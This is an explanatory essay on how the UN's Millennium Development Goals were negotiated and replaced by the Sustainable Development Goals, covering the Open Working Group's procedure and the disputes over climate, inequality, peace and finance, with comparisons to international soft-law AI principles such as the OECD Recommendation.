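# What the replacement of the Millennium Development Goals can teach about updating international AI principles

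## What are the Millennium and Sustainable Development Goals, and what are international AI principles?

The Millennium Development Goals (MDGs) were eight goals for reducing poverty, hunger, illness and lack of schooling in the world's poorer countries by 2015. Officials of the United Nations and other international organisations compiled them in 2001 from the Millennium Declaration, which the UN's member states had approved the year before. In September 2015 the UN replaced them with seventeen Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), which apply to every country and run to 2030. International AI principles are more recent texts in which groups of governments set out how people should develop, use and govern artificial intelligence. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly wealthy countries, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on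 AI in 2019.

The UN's global goals and international AI principles are similar enough to make a comparison useful. Neither is legally binding on states. Both required governments that disagreed about a good deal to settle on one wording, which becomes outdated over time. The UN has already replaced one complete set of goals with another, after three years of talks, so there is a record of what such a revision involves and where it goes wrong.

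### Who wrote the MDGs

Throughout the 1990s the UN held large conferences on children, education, women, population and the environment. Each produced a declaration with targets, which then faded from public attention. Jan Vandemoortele, a UN official who helped to draft the MDGs, feared the same would happen to the Millennium Declaration. According to his paper *Advancing the global development agenda post-2015* (Vandemoortele, 2012), a group of mostly UN experts put selected promises from the Declaration in a separate list in 2001 to keep them in view for longer.

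By then a rival list existed, the International Development Goals. The OECD committee through which donor governments coordinate their aid had drawn it up in 1996, and the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) had endorsed it. *The Millennium Development Goals (MDGs)* (Hulme, 2023) describes a dispute over the two lists at a World Bank seminar in Washington in March 2001. Mark Malloch Brown, then head of the UN Development Programme (UNDP), spoke as if the UN's list had replaced the OECD's. Colin Bradford, who had taken part in the meetings behind the OECD list, objected that parliaments would see that the agencies could not agree on their own aims. He wrote out a table matching the two lists and passed round photocopies. A task force from the OECD, the World Bank, the IMF and UNDP then merged the lists, and the result appeared in September 2001 as a four-page annex to a report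 by the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan.

These officials decided very little for themselves, according to McArthur (2016) in *The Declaration of the Millennium Development Goals*. A team under Michael Doyle, an Assistant Secretary-General, found 18 commitments in the Declaration, called them targets and sorted them under eight headings. McArthur, who worked on the UN's later action plan for the goals, counts one substantive change, the choice of 1990 as the starting year for measuring progress. Hulme sees more politics in the process. The Declaration placed gender equality among the promises that negotiators did not mean to carry forward, but the task force made it a separate goal. Reproductive health had been on the OECD's list, but it was dropped because a small group of UN members would not accept it. Both accounts can be right. Governments had agreed to the Declaration's wording, but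 officials chose which parts of it became goals and targets, and that choice decided what donors and ministries would track for the next fourteen years.

### Goal, target, indicator

The annex has three layers. A goal is a broad aim, a target is a more specific result under it, and an indicator is a statistic used to track that result. Child mortality is the easiest example to follow through all three, but new technology, which came under the last and vaguest of the eight goals, better shows what the layers are for. The 2001 entries below follow the United Nations annex but are shortened and reworded in places. The later indicators come from the *Official list of MDGs* (2015), in which the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA) reprinted the list as it stood in January 2008.

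| Layer | Child mortality | New technology |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Goal 4: reduce child mortality | Goal 8: develop a global partnership for development |
| Target | Reduce the under-five mortality rate by two thirds between 1990 and 2015 | Work with companies to spread the benefits of new technologies, above all in computing and telecommunications |
| Indicators, 2001 | Under-five mortality rate; infant mortality rate; share of one-year-olds immunised against measles | Telephone lines and personal computers per 1,000 people |
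| Indicators, 2008 | The same three | Fixed telephone lines, mobile subscriptions and internet users per 100 people |

Goals and targets, McArthur stresses, rest on agreements between governments, whereas experts proposed the indicators and could improve them as data improved. The technology indicators could therefore move from desktop computers to mobile phones without a summit, while the wording of the target stayed the same. Changing the targets themselves took new commitments from heads of government, made at a World Summit in 2005, including one to universal access to reproductive health. In 2006 the UN added three targets and reworded a fourth. The list grew from 18 targets to 21, and from 48 indicators to 60.

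A technical detail such as the baseline year can change what a promise requires. The Millennium Declaration, adopted in September 2000, had pledged to cut child deaths by two thirds of their "current rates", which presumably meant the rates of 2000. Doyle's team measured from 1990 instead. In an invented country where 90 of every 1,000 children died before the age of five in 1990 and 75 in 2000, the target for 2015 would be 25 if measured from 2000, but 30 if measured from 1990, because progress made in the 1990s would count. McArthur gives two reasons for the choice. Data for 2000 did not yet exist for many countries, and the earlier year fitted past trends better, which eased the pressure on leaders. The second reason is a political judgement, made by a handful of officials.

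### What critics objected to

Three complaints about the MDGs shaped what came after them. The first was about how the goals were drafted. *What Do the 2015 SDG Negotiations Teach Us for a Beyond-2030 Framework?* (von Haaren and Berger, 2026) reports that because a few experts from international organisations had formulated the goals, many countries felt little ownership and were slow to act on them. *Limitations of the Millennium Development Goals* (Fehling, Nelson and Venkatapuram, 2013), a review of 90 articles, found the same objection, that a few stakeholders had created the goals without adequate involvement by developing countries. The review was a search for limitations, so it shows what critics said but not how many people agreed with them. Vandemoortele's criticism carries more weight because he was criticising his own work. He thought the goals were a success but still told the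 UN not to repeat the process.

The second complaint was that the goals left issues out. The Declaration had dealt with peace and human rights as well as poverty, but the goals omitted most of what it said about the first two. Critics also argued that the goals addressed the symptoms of poverty and not its causes. Vandemoortele made the strong counterargument that a list cannot be both short and complete, and he wrote that one that tried to cover all of human wellbeing would "implode under its own weight". He wanted people to read the targets as illustrations of development as a whole, including the parts that no target mentioned. In practice, groups whose issue was left out lobbied for a target of their own.

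Goals 1 to 7 described results that poorer countries had to reach. Goal 8 dealt with what rich countries owed in aid, trade and debt relief, but none of its seven targets had a deadline. According to Hulme, this was because the OECD countries would agree on a direction but not on amounts or dates. Von Haaren and Berger argue that the arrangement cemented the old relationship between donor and recipient.

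Even so, most people who worked with the MDGs did not consider them a failure. *Progress, Prospects and Lessons from the MDGs* (Rippin, 2013), a background paper for the UN panel considering a successor, credits them with bringing development back onto the international agenda and overcoming donors' weariness with aid. The dispute after 2010 was therefore mostly about who should write the next list, what should be on it and which countries it should cover, and few people seriously opposed the format itself.

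### What the SDGs changed

In September 2015 all 193 UN member states adopted the 17 SDGs and their 169 targets as part of the 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development. The most important change from the MDGs is that the goals are universal, so they cover poverty, inequality and emissions in Germany and Japan as well as in poorer countries. But the agenda keeps the older UN principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all states share the task but their responsibilities vary with their means. It also lets countries set their own priorities and indicators.

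The SDGs also cover much more than the MDGs did, including climate change, inequality, economic growth, peace and governance. Governments declared the goals indivisible, meaning that a country should not pursue some at the expense of others, and set up a regular review, which the MDGs had lacked. In *From the Millennium Development Goals to the Sustainable Development Goals*, Fukuda-Parr (2016) looks mainly at gender and judges that the new goals fix several of the main shortcomings of the old ones.

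The SDGs have about eight times as many targets as the MDGs ended with. Vandemoortele had warned in 2012 that a successor to the MDGs might turn into an unfocused wish list. Whether the wider coverage was worth the added length depends on what governments did with the goals after 2015.

### The AI principles, and what soft law is

Four international texts on AI matter most for the comparison:

- The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five principles for trustworthy AI and five recommendations to governments. The OECD has revised it twice, in 2023 and 2024.
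- The G20 AI Principles, which the leaders of the G20 group of large economies welcomed at Osaka in June 2019, take their content from the OECD text. They brought in China, Russia and other countries outside the OECD.
- UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. It is longer than the OECD text and gives more room to human rights, culture and the environment.
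- The Global Digital Compact is a UN agreement of September 2024 on digital cooperation in general. In its section on AI, member states agreed to set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on governing the technology.

All four are soft law, as are both sets of development goals. States accept soft law as a political commitment, but it is not legally binding, so no court can enforce it. Under OECD rules, a Decision of the Council binds every member that did not abstain, while a Recommendation does not bind members but carries an expectation that governments "will do their best to implement" it.

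McArthur recalls that from mid-2001 until September 2005, American officials would say that the United States supported the goals of the Millennium Declaration but not the Millennium Development Goals. This position made little sense, since the MDGs' targets came straight from the Declaration, but nothing stopped the United States from holding it, and no penalty followed.

The wording of soft law still matters. At a conference on development finance in Monterrey, Mexico, in 2002, governments urged rich countries to make efforts "towards the target" of giving 0.7 per cent of national product in aid. McArthur reports that senior European and American diplomats negotiated that sentence painstakingly and that the Americans insisted on the word "towards". Negotiators argue over a single word because they expect others to quote it back at them. Campaigners, auditors and other governments do so,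 and much of the force of soft law comes from them.

### A result by a date, or a way to behave

A development goal is a result to reach by a certain date, whereas an AI principle describes how people should behave and has no end date. This difference affects nearly everything else in the comparison.

One MDG target was to cut the death rate of young children by two thirds between 1990 and 2015, so in 2015 anyone with the figures could check whether the world had met it. Under the OECD Recommendation, AI systems "should be robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle", but this principle has no deadline and no agreed number for measuring a country's progress. The OECD does ask governments to develop comparable indicators for AI and to gather evidence on how well they are carrying out the principles, but the principles have no specific targets that indicators could track.

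The contrast is a little less sharp than this pair suggests, because several of the MDGs were not really results either. *Written evidence submitted by Professor Simon Maxwell*, a development economist's submission to a committee of the British parliament, describes halving poverty as an outcome but "ensure environmental sustainability" as pure process, and calls Goal 8 a mish-mash. Goal 8's undated targets on trade and technology read much like AI principles. Rich countries had also committed themselves to less on these targets than on any other part of the list.

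An end date also forces governments to decide whether to revise. The drafters in 2001 wanted the goals and targets to be few and "stable over time", and they mostly were until the deadline, when governments had to extend the list, replace it or let it lapse. The OECD similarly hoped its AI Recommendation would be flexible enough to last in a fast-moving field, but it set no expiry date. Instead, the responsible committee must report, within five years of a revision and at least every ten years after that, on whether the Recommendation is still relevant. The next report is therefore due by May 2029, and the committee can conclude that nothing needs to change.

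## How were the Millennium Development Goals replaced?

At a summit on the MDGs in 2010, five years before their deadline, UN member states asked the Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, to recommend what should follow them. The General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, had also agreed to hold a conference on sustainable development in Rio de Janeiro in June 2012, twenty years after the Earth Summit there. That conference, Rio+20, started a second process for writing new goals, although governments had not planned it as a way to replace the MDGs. According to IISD's *7th and 8th Sessions of the Intergovernmental Negotiations* (2015), for several years no one was quite sure whether or how the two processes would merge. IISD, the International Institute for Sustainable Development, sends reporters to UN talks and publishes their summaries as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

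### Two tracks

Ban's track had six strands, including a task team of UN experts and several rounds of consultation. The most prominent was the High-Level Panel on the Post-2015 Development Agenda, which he set up in 2012. It had 27 members from inside and outside government, most of whom worked on development, and its co-chairs were the presidents of Indonesia and Liberia and the British prime minister, David Cameron. In May 2013 the panel proposed a list of goals that was somewhat longer than the MDGs but still mostly about poverty. Von Haaren and Berger repeat Fukuda-Parr's explanation that donor countries expected a focus on poverty to win more support from their own voters.

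The other track began in Colombia's foreign ministry, where Paula Caballero was director for economic, social and environmental affairs. The planned themes of the Rio conference were the "green economy" and the reform of UN bodies, and she later wrote in Impakter, an online magazine, that neither was compelling to a broad audience. In early January 2011 she suggested to a few colleagues that Colombia propose a new set of goals. These would borrow the MDGs' format but cover the environment and the economy as well as poverty, and apply to rich countries too. She and the deputy foreign minister, Patti Londoño, won President Juan Manuel Santos's backing within weeks. *Redefining Development* (Caballero and Londoño 2022) reprints the papers they circulated. Colombia issued the first alone on 8 February 2011, Guatemala joined the second in August, and Peru joined the third in December.

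### Why most governments did not want new goals

Many poorer countries saw the proposal as a threat. If the goals applied to everyone, donors might no longer feel bound to concentrate their money on poor countries, and a longer list would spread the same money over more causes. The MDGs were also unfinished, and countries had spent nearly a decade learning to work with them. Farrukh Khan, a Pakistani diplomat, became the spokesman on this subject for the G77 and China, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries at the UN. He recalls in *The SDG Story* (2016) that changing the rules again looked to him like "yet another half-baked, crazy idea".

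Aid agencies had a similar worry because they had built their programmes around the MDGs and did not want to rebuild them. One Country's *Did the creation of Agenda 2030 forge a new way of engaging*, a review of an insider history of the talks, quotes the history's statement that most member states felt threatened because they had invested in the MDGs.

Distrust of the Rio conference itself made matters worse. Developing countries suspected richer ones of using the "green economy" to get a climate agreement indirectly, and feared that new conditions on aid and trade would follow. Oil producers and large emerging economies also worried about their fossil fuel industries.

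Caballero responded mostly by reassuring people. According to von Haaren and Berger, she avoided suggesting that the new goals should replace the MDGs, kept Colombia from appearing to side with any bloc, and concentrated on individual delegates who could persuade others. In March 2012 she and her minister flew to Delhi and persuaded the Indian government, one of the main doubters. But in his foreword to *Redefining Development*, Santos writes that the idea his officials brought him in February 2011 was to replace the MDGs. Either he remembers the story as simpler than it was, or Colombia was more candid at home than at the UN. The African countries were still not reassured when the drafting group finally met in March 2013. Chad, speaking for them, insisted that new goals must not take anything away from the MDGs.

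### The bargain at Rio

By the spring of 2012 the argument had moved from whether to have new goals to who should write them. Rich countries wanted the Secretary-General to do it, as his predecessor's officials had done in 2001. They told Khan that the General Assembly would in effect give a veto to diplomats who knew little about conditions on the ground. He had some sympathy with that view but doubted that experts chosen by the Secretary-General would do better, and he knew that the G77 would never accept them. The G77 wanted a process in the General Assembly open to every country.

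A week before the conference opened, Cameron announced that Ban was setting up the High-Level Panel. "The news came like a bullet," Khan writes. Some members of his own bloc accused him of knowing about it in advance. The G77 hardened its position, and so did the European Union, which had been edging towards a compromise.

Governments agreed on a working group of 30 government representatives, nominated through the UN's five regional groups and reporting to the General Assembly. It was small enough to function, and governments would control it. The conference ended on 22 June 2012 with an agreement, *The Future We Want*, which asked for goals that were concise, limited in number and applicable to all countries. At the G77's insistence, the agreement settled the procedure but left the subjects of the goals open.

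### Seventy countries in thirty seats

The regional groups were to name their 30 representatives by that September. Far more than 30 countries wanted to take part, and six months of talks failed to settle the membership. Diplomats eventually agreed that countries could share a seat. Third World Network, a group that campaigns on behalf of developing countries, noted that this was new for a General Assembly body with limited membership.

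The General Assembly approved the Open Working Group's list of members on 22 January 2013, and IISD's *1st Session of the UN General Assembly's (UNGA) OWG on SDGs* (2013) gives it in full. Six countries had their own seats, pairs of countries shared nine seats, groups of three shared fourteen, and Algeria, Egypt, Morocco and Tunisia shared one. The group had 70 member countries, and others could attend and speak.

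Some of the groups sharing a seat were unusual, such as Iran with Japan and Nepal, and Bangladesh with South Korea and Saudi Arabia. Governments used to speaking through the G77 or the European Union now had to work out what to say with the one or two countries sharing their seat, and the large blocs lost some of their influence. Gasper (2019), in *The road to the Sustainable Development Goals*, counts nineteen of the thirty voices as largely from developing countries, where before there would have been a single G77 position. The effect had limits, because some groups were natural allies (Canada, Israel and the United States, for instance) and like-minded countries kept working together across seats.

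The group first met on 14 March 2013 and elected two co-chairs, Macharia Kamau and Csaba Kőrösi, the UN ambassadors of Kenya and Hungary. An African co-chair mattered because African governments were especially afraid of losing aid. Countries that shared a seat were not eligible, and Kenya and Hungary each had their own. At the same meeting, Mexico asked the co-chairs to record that it would not recognise any right of veto, since consensus did not mean unanimity. Peru supported the statement, which left open what would happen if a single country held out at the end.

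### A year of evidence, then one text

The group began with a stocktaking phase that lasted almost a year, during which it drafted nothing. In eight meetings between March 2013 and February 2014, totalling 29 working days, delegates heard from invited experts and discussed one subject after another, starting with the less controversial ones. This gave smaller delegations time to learn the subjects and consult their capitals. It also meant that the same diplomats, most of them based in New York, saw each other month after month before they had a draft to negotiate.

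Meanwhile, the two tracks began to converge. At a General Assembly event on the MDGs on 25 September 2013, governments called for a single set of goals for all countries, to be adopted at a summit in September 2015. They asked Ban to pull all the proposals together in a report by the end of 2014, before negotiations among all the member states.

In February 2014 Kamau and Kőrösi released a list of 19 "focus areas", and on 3 March, as IISD (2014) reported, the group began what it called the consensus-building phase, which had five sessions. In the usual UN method, delegations propose amendments to a draft on a screen, and the text fills with rival wordings that each side then defends. The co-chairs refused to work that way. They and their secretariat did all the drafting and issued a revised text before each session. They did not hand difficult issues to smaller groups, so that they could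 trade one issue against another. When delegations pressed for on-screen negotiation, the co-chairs circulated a 182-page compilation of every proposed amendment. Countries could see that their suggestions had been recorded and that the document was useless as a basis for talks.

The draft of 2 June 2014 had 17 goals and 212 targets. According to Gasper, a powerful country that he does not name made new demands the night before the final session. Kamau said it could raise them in front of everyone the next day, but it did not. After talks through the night, the group finished on 19 July, a day late according to IISD (2014), and adopted 17 goals and 169 targets by acclamation. Some later accounts say the group finished in June, but IISD's reports were written at the time.

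### Why the panel's proposal lost

On 10 September 2014 the General Assembly decided that the working group's proposal would be the "main basis" for the new goals. Other contributions, including the panel's, could still be considered, but from then on the SDGs were going to succeed the MDGs. Governments passed over the panel's report even though it had been finished more than a year earlier and was well received.

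The panel was in a weaker position than the working group because the Secretary-General had chosen the panel's members, whereas seventy governments had negotiated the working group's text. Some member states also regarded the panel as a donors' project. The G77 had a strong interest in keeping the working group's text unchanged. Its members had made concessions to get it, particularly on peace and justice, and feared that reopening one point would lead to further concessions or the collapse of the whole agreement.

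Their opponents' poor timing helped. Few people had expected the working group to agree on anything, although its co-chairs kept promising a nearly finished set of goals. Skiles writes in *The Post-2015 Story So Far*, a summary of a New York University report from May 2015, that many outsiders and some governments had planned their lobbying for 2015 because they assumed the real bargaining would come just before the summit. By the time they noticed, much of the UN membership thought the job was done.

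Ban's report was their last chance to get the goals changed. His team came under pressure to use it to open the way for changes, but other governments told him that he had no mandate to do so. The version he released in December 2014 kept all 17 goals and suggested arranging them under six "essential elements". This suggestion had little effect on the talks that followed.

None of this had much to do with whether the panel's list was better. Someone who wanted a short set of goals the public could remember would probably have preferred it.

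### The 2015 talks

All 193 member states took part in the last stage, which had eight sessions between 19 January and 2 August 2015. Kamau stayed on, joined by David Donoghue, the Irish ambassador, who had been a delegate in the working group. The format was closer to UN tradition. The public could not watch, and blocs such as the G77 and the European Union again spoke before individual countries.

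Since the goals were largely settled, delegates spent most of their time on the opening declaration, how to pay for the goals, and a system for reviewing progress. The European Union and others wanted technical corrections to some targets, and the G77 resisted most of them. A separate UN conference on development finance, in Addis Ababa from 13 to 16 July, dealt with part of the financing, but governments then disagreed about how closely to tie its results to the goals.

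The final round began on 20 July. Donoghue and Kamau again controlled the draft, and they issued new versions on 26, 30 and 31 July and 1 August. Where delegations could not agree, they often chose vaguer wording or reused sentences that governments had already accepted at Rio. They also threatened to present a take-it-or-leave-it final text. Bilateral deals settled some of the last points. The talks overran by two days, including one all-night meeting, and the co-facilitators declared the text adopted at 6.25 p.m. on Sunday 2 August. Heads of state and government approved it at a summit that opened on 25 September.

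### How far to trust the people who were there

Much of what is known about the private side of these talks comes from the negotiators. Donoghue co-wrote a book on the final stage, and Kamau co-wrote one on the whole process. Caballero, Londoño and Khan have written about Rio. Gasper's article draws mainly on such accounts. Von Haaren and Berger also rely on them, but add a few interviews. When all of these sources praise the co-chairs, some may be repeating what the co-chairs wrote about themselves.

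The memoirs contain mistakes and differ over who deserves credit. Khan at one point names Somalia instead of Liberia as the home of one of the panel's co-chairs. He says that he proposed modelling the working group on the committee that designed the Green Climate Fund, a UN fund for climate projects, but Caballero and Londoño list a Colombian paper from early June 2012 that proposed the same model. He also remembers drafting the crucial six paragraphs at Rio with Caballero, whereas in Gasper's account the Brazilian chair of the conference brokered the agreement. These accounts don't flatly contradict each other, since several people can work on one text, but none is reliable enough to establish whose idea something was.

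Two other accounts come from better-placed witnesses, though neither is entirely independent. *Getting to 2030* (Chasek, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) is by reporters for the Earth Negotiations Bulletin who followed every session of both the working group and the 2015 talks. It describes the result as a balance among competing interests, a less enthusiastic verdict than the memoirs give. Pamela Chasek later co-wrote Kamau's book. *The Southern origins of sustainable development goals* (Fukuda-Parr and Muchhala, 2020) uses archives and interviews to study the part developing countries played. Muchhala had covered the talks for Third World Network, which was not neutral in them.

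The memoirs are most believable where they include awkward admissions. Khan had no reason to invent his early contempt for the idea, or the colleagues who told him that his compromise had condemned the goals to oblivion. The memoirs are also reliable on the order of events, which UN documents and IISD's reports mostly confirm, but they are least reliable on why the talks succeeded.

### Why agreement was possible

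Insiders mostly credit the procedure for what the working group achieved. *Breaking the mold* (Chasek and Wagner, 2016) notes that the group started when delegates were preoccupied with failed talks and fatigue, so a general mood of cooperation cannot explain its success. Von Haaren and Berger find that it reached bolder compromises than either the panel or the 2015 talks. This suggests that the procedure helped, but it isn't a clean test, because the 2015 talks inherited the working group's text, which many governments refused to reopen, and so had less room to be bold. The new format also wasn't essential to reaching some kind of deal, since the 2015 talks reached one with countries negotiating in blocs again.

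Delegations could have taken the drafting away from Kamau and his fellow co-chairs at any time, but they did not do so during two sets of talks. This is better evidence of trust than the praise at the closing sessions, where diplomats routinely thank the chair. It is harder to know whether other capable ambassadors would have earned the same trust.

World politics helped too. The 2008 financial crisis had weakened the authority of rich countries, and aid mattered less to many governments than it had in 2001, so a list written by donors was no longer acceptable. The American government was willing to discuss subjects that its predecessors had ruled out. The Rio conference also happened to fall three years before the MDGs expired, which Gasper considers vital because it left time for a year of stocktaking. Cooperation was still difficult. Climate talks had collapsed in Copenhagen in 2009, and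 Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, while the working group was sitting. Hege (2025), in *Are the key innovations of the Paris Climate Agreement*, contrasts the 2015 agreements with the present, when the prospects for such cooperation look much less certain.

The memoirs give less attention to how little the agreement required of anyone. Even reporting on progress was voluntary. In July 2014 several governments threatened to block the working group's text over sexual and reproductive rights. They backed down after the co-chairs reminded them that each government would decide how to carry out the goals, and that they could veto the text in public if they wanted to. The procedure and the co-chairs probably explain why governments agreed on this particular list, but the weak obligations do more to explain why all 193 could sign it.

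## How did new issues get onto the list, and why were some kept off?

The UN had already added subjects to its goals once before the SDG talks, without negotiating over the list. At the World Summit in New York in September 2005, heads of government made four promises that went beyond the MDGs. They would pursue full employment and decent work, achieve universal access to reproductive health by 2015, come as close as possible to treating everyone who needed HIV drugs by 2010, and significantly slow biodiversity loss by 2010.

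### Adding targets without reopening the goals

Kofi Annan turned these promises into targets the following summer. In the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the work of the Organization* (2006), he recommended adding employment to the existing goal on poverty, reproductive health to the one on maternal health, HIV treatment to the one on disease, and biodiversity to the one on the environment. On 2 October 2006 the General Assembly "took note" of his report, a UN phrase for acknowledging a document without endorsing it. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the indicators* (2007), an expert group recommended indicators in March 2007, member states took note of the complete framework later that year, and the UN was to start using it in 2008. This is why some accounts date the additions to 2006 and others to 2008. Annan spoke of four new targets,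 but McArthur counts three, because the employment target absorbed an older one on work for young people.

No government had to vote on the MDGs. Heads of government had already accepted the promises, and the eight goals kept their titles. *Greater Cooperation Urged Between 'Politically Powerful' Nations, Weaker Countries in South* (2006), the United Nations' press summary of the October meeting, reports the American delegate's objection that nobody should change the goals, since the 2005 summit had defined them as those of 2000. The Dutch delegate replied that the same summit had agreed to the new targets. By then the Assembly had already taken note, and the Americans had no resolution on the targets to block.

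Reproductive health was the hardest of the four to add. *Reproductive Health and the Millennium Development Goals* describes how the Holy See and a few conservative Muslim governments, whose alliance later fell apart, kept it out of the Millennium Declaration and the MDGs. Yamin and Boulanger (2013) write in *From Transforming Power to Counting Numbers* that the UN added the target late and against substantial political opposition. At the October 2006 meeting, the Holy See's observer still wanted governments to treat reproductive health as part of reducing maternal deaths, but it became a separate target.

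The wording also became firmer. The summit had promised only to come "as close as possible" to universal HIV treatment, and Annan kept that qualification in 2006, but the 2007 framework dropped it and set a target of achieving universal access by 2010. Officials could strengthen the promise because governments were not negotiating the text line by line, although a government that had insisted on the qualification had reason to feel cheated.

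The method was simple but slow. Two of the four targets were due in 2010, only two years after the UN began to use them. The method also worked only for subjects that leaders had already agreed on and that fitted under one of the eight goals. Peace, for example, did not fit under any of them.

### Easy subjects first

The Open Working Group could put anything on its list, so the order in which it discussed subjects mattered. It discussed food, water, jobs, health and education in the spring of 2013. It did not discuss climate change until January 2014, or inequality, peace and the rule of law until its last stocktaking meeting that February. In May, Csaba Kőrösi noted general agreement that the six subjects inherited from the MDGs (poverty, food, education, health, gender and water) should become goals. Governments had not yet decided whether or how to include most of the newer subjects.

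Von Haaren and Berger credit this order with building trust before the disputes began. It also left little time to resolve them. IISD reported that disagreements over climate change, reproductive rights and the rule of law were all threatening the agreement in the group's final week, in mid-July 2014. One of von Haaren and Berger's interviewees blamed the deadline for leaving some targets without numbers, while another thought it had prevented opponents from reopening points already won.

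The best contemporary record of the arguments is the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *12th Session of the UN General Assembly's (UNGA) OWG on SDGs* (2014), which covers the June 2014 talks target by target. The sessions were informal, so the reporters did not name the countries that spoke. Von Haaren and Berger name the countries, relying mostly on participants' accounts.

### Climate change: a goal without a temperature

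Small island states, the poorest countries and campaign groups wanted a separate goal on climate change, but Saudi Arabia and other Arab states, China, South Africa and the United States did not. Governments were already negotiating a climate agreement, due in Paris in December 2015, under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, and many delegations said the SDGs should not prejudge it.

The June 2014 draft offered two titles for the climate goal, one of which in effect put off writing the goal until after the Paris climate conference. The first target was to keep global warming below "x°C". Some delegations wanted to replace the x with 1.5 or 2 degrees, but many wanted to delete the target because the number was still being negotiated elsewhere.

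Supporters of a climate goal got Goal 13 but gave up including a temperature limit in it. A footnote to the goal acknowledges the UN climate convention as the primary forum for negotiating the global response. The loss turned out to be small, because the Paris Agreement set a temperature limit less than three months after the UN adopted the SDGs. Deferring to another forum worked in this case because its negotiators had a deadline and met it.

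A smaller quarrel followed in 2015 over who should benefit from climate finance. Island states argued for more, as the working group had agreed, while the least developed countries thought they deserved it more. The two groups settled it between themselves by having both groups mentioned in the same target.

### Inequality: a goal with a modest target

"Promoting equality" was one of the co-chairs' 19 focus areas in February 2014, but by the May session it was no longer a separate area. It came back in the June draft as a goal to reduce inequality within and among countries. Latin American governments in particular had pressed for it, along with civil society groups. Donor countries mostly saw inequality as a problem only so far as it kept people poor, and the United States especially opposed a commitment to reduce inequality between countries. In June many delegations still wanted to drop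 the goal and spread its contents across the others. Supporters replied that a separate goal would send a stronger political message.

The goal survived, but its main target on income requires only that the incomes of the poorest 40 per cent grow faster than the national average. This leaves out the gap between the top and the bottom. Suppose that the poorest 40 per cent and the richest 1 per cent of a country each receive 15 per cent of all income. If incomes grow by 3 per cent for the poorest, 6 per cent for the richest and 1.6 per cent for everyone in between, average growth is just under 2.5 per cent. The country meets the target, although the gap between its richest and poorest people has widened. The indicator chosen later did not correct this.

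### Peace and justice: what went into the title

The European Union wanted two goals, one on peaceful societies and one on the rule of law. African countries and states with recent conflicts, such as Timor-Leste, supported a goal on peace. Brazil, India and Nicaragua, among others, thought such a goal would distract from economic development, or that peace would follow from development. China and the other permanent members of the Security Council feared the goal would become a way to demand reform of the Council.

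The alliances were different on the rule of law. Guatemala, Colombia, the United States, Britain and France wanted it included, while the G77 and China argued that it would reduce national sovereignty. Arab states also wanted the goals to refer to foreign occupation, but Israel and the United States opposed the reference.

Negotiators settled on a single goal. The draft title in June included "rule of law", but the adopted title refers to access to justice, and the rule of law appears in one of the goal's targets. Foreign occupation went into the introductory text. In the 2015 talks the goal was again in doubt, and governments weakened the language on human rights and deleted a reference to democracy. The result was still a large gain for the goal's supporters, because the MDGs had omitted nearly all of these subjects. They lost mainly prominence, since far more people read the titles of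 the goals than the targets.

### Shared rivers: two words that made a promise optional

Pakistan and other downstream countries wanted a commitment on managing rivers that cross borders. Pakistan shared its seat with India, which lies upstream on the Indus. India, China and Egypt opposed the idea. Von Haaren and Berger conclude that the proposal was not taken up, and add that none of the three had ratified the UN's water convention.

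That explanation is a little too strong. Target 6.5, as adopted, calls on countries to manage water resources "including through transboundary cooperation as appropriate". Downstream countries got cooperation mentioned, but the words "as appropriate" gave upstream countries a concession by letting each government judge when to cooperate. Egypt also doesn't fit the explanation well, because it is at the downstream end of the Nile. It may have been protecting the large share of the river that older agreements give it.

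### Money, trade and technology

UN negotiators call the resources needed to reach a goal its "means of implementation". They include aid and other finance, trade rules and access to technology. The G77 and China wanted specific means attached to every goal, with concrete financial commitments and reforms to how global trade and finance are run. Western countries preferred something general, and Japan strongly opposed the G77's approach. Some rich countries said trade belonged at the World Trade Organization, climate finance in the climate talks and aid at the Addis Ababa conference on development finance. In June 2014 Germany, speaking also for France and Switzerland, said it was too early to negotiate the subject because a separate committee of experts on finance was still at work.

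The working group gave both sides what they had asked for by attaching means of implementation to each goal and also creating a separate goal for them, Goal 17. Of the 169 adopted targets, 62 concern these means, 43 under the first sixteen goals and 19 under Goal 17. This one dispute therefore produced more than a third of the targets, and many of those are vague. The final list left out a draft target for a code of conduct for multinational companies.

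Deferring to another forum hurt the poorer countries more on finance than it had on climate. Critics said that the Addis Ababa conference produced no new money. The G77 had wanted to keep its options open in case the conference's result was disappointing, but it accepted the result as part of the 2030 Agenda after the United States made last-minute deals with the bloc and South Africa. The poorer countries did better on technology. Governments had already agreed at Rio on a process for setting up a body to help countries share technology, campaigners lobbied for the body, and the 2015 talks created it. It probably helped that the principle was already settled, so the dispute in 2015 was about the body's form.

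### Softer wording and ambiguity

Negotiators most often settled disputes by weakening the verb in a target or removing a figure from it. The table compares some targets in the June 2014 draft, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin recorded them, with the 2030 Agenda. The wording is shortened.

| Subject | Draft, June 2014 | Adopted, September 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable energy | Double its share of the world's energy by 2030 | Increase its share substantially by 2030 |
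| Fossil fuel subsidies | Phase out inefficient subsidies by 2030 | "Rationalise" inefficient subsidies, with no date |
| Waste | Cut waste per person by x per cent by 2030 | Reduce waste substantially by 2030 |
| Food waste | At least halve it per person, in shops and homes, by 2030 | Halve it per person, in shops and homes, by 2030 |

The food waste target kept its number, even though some delegations had doubted that there was enough data to support it. For some other targets, the working group ran out of time to replace the placeholder "x" with a figure. The European Union and the United States wanted more precise targets in 2015, but the G77 strongly resisted changing them, partly because emerging economies feared binding commitments. The compromise was to write "substantially" instead of a number.

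Negotiators also used ambiguous wording, which lets each side believe it has won, whereas softer wording makes it clear that governments have promised less. The main example is the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". Brazil, China, India and many poorer countries wanted it to cover all the goals, while several Western countries thought it applied only to environmental ones. The 2030 Agenda reaffirms the principle but does not settle what each country must do under it.

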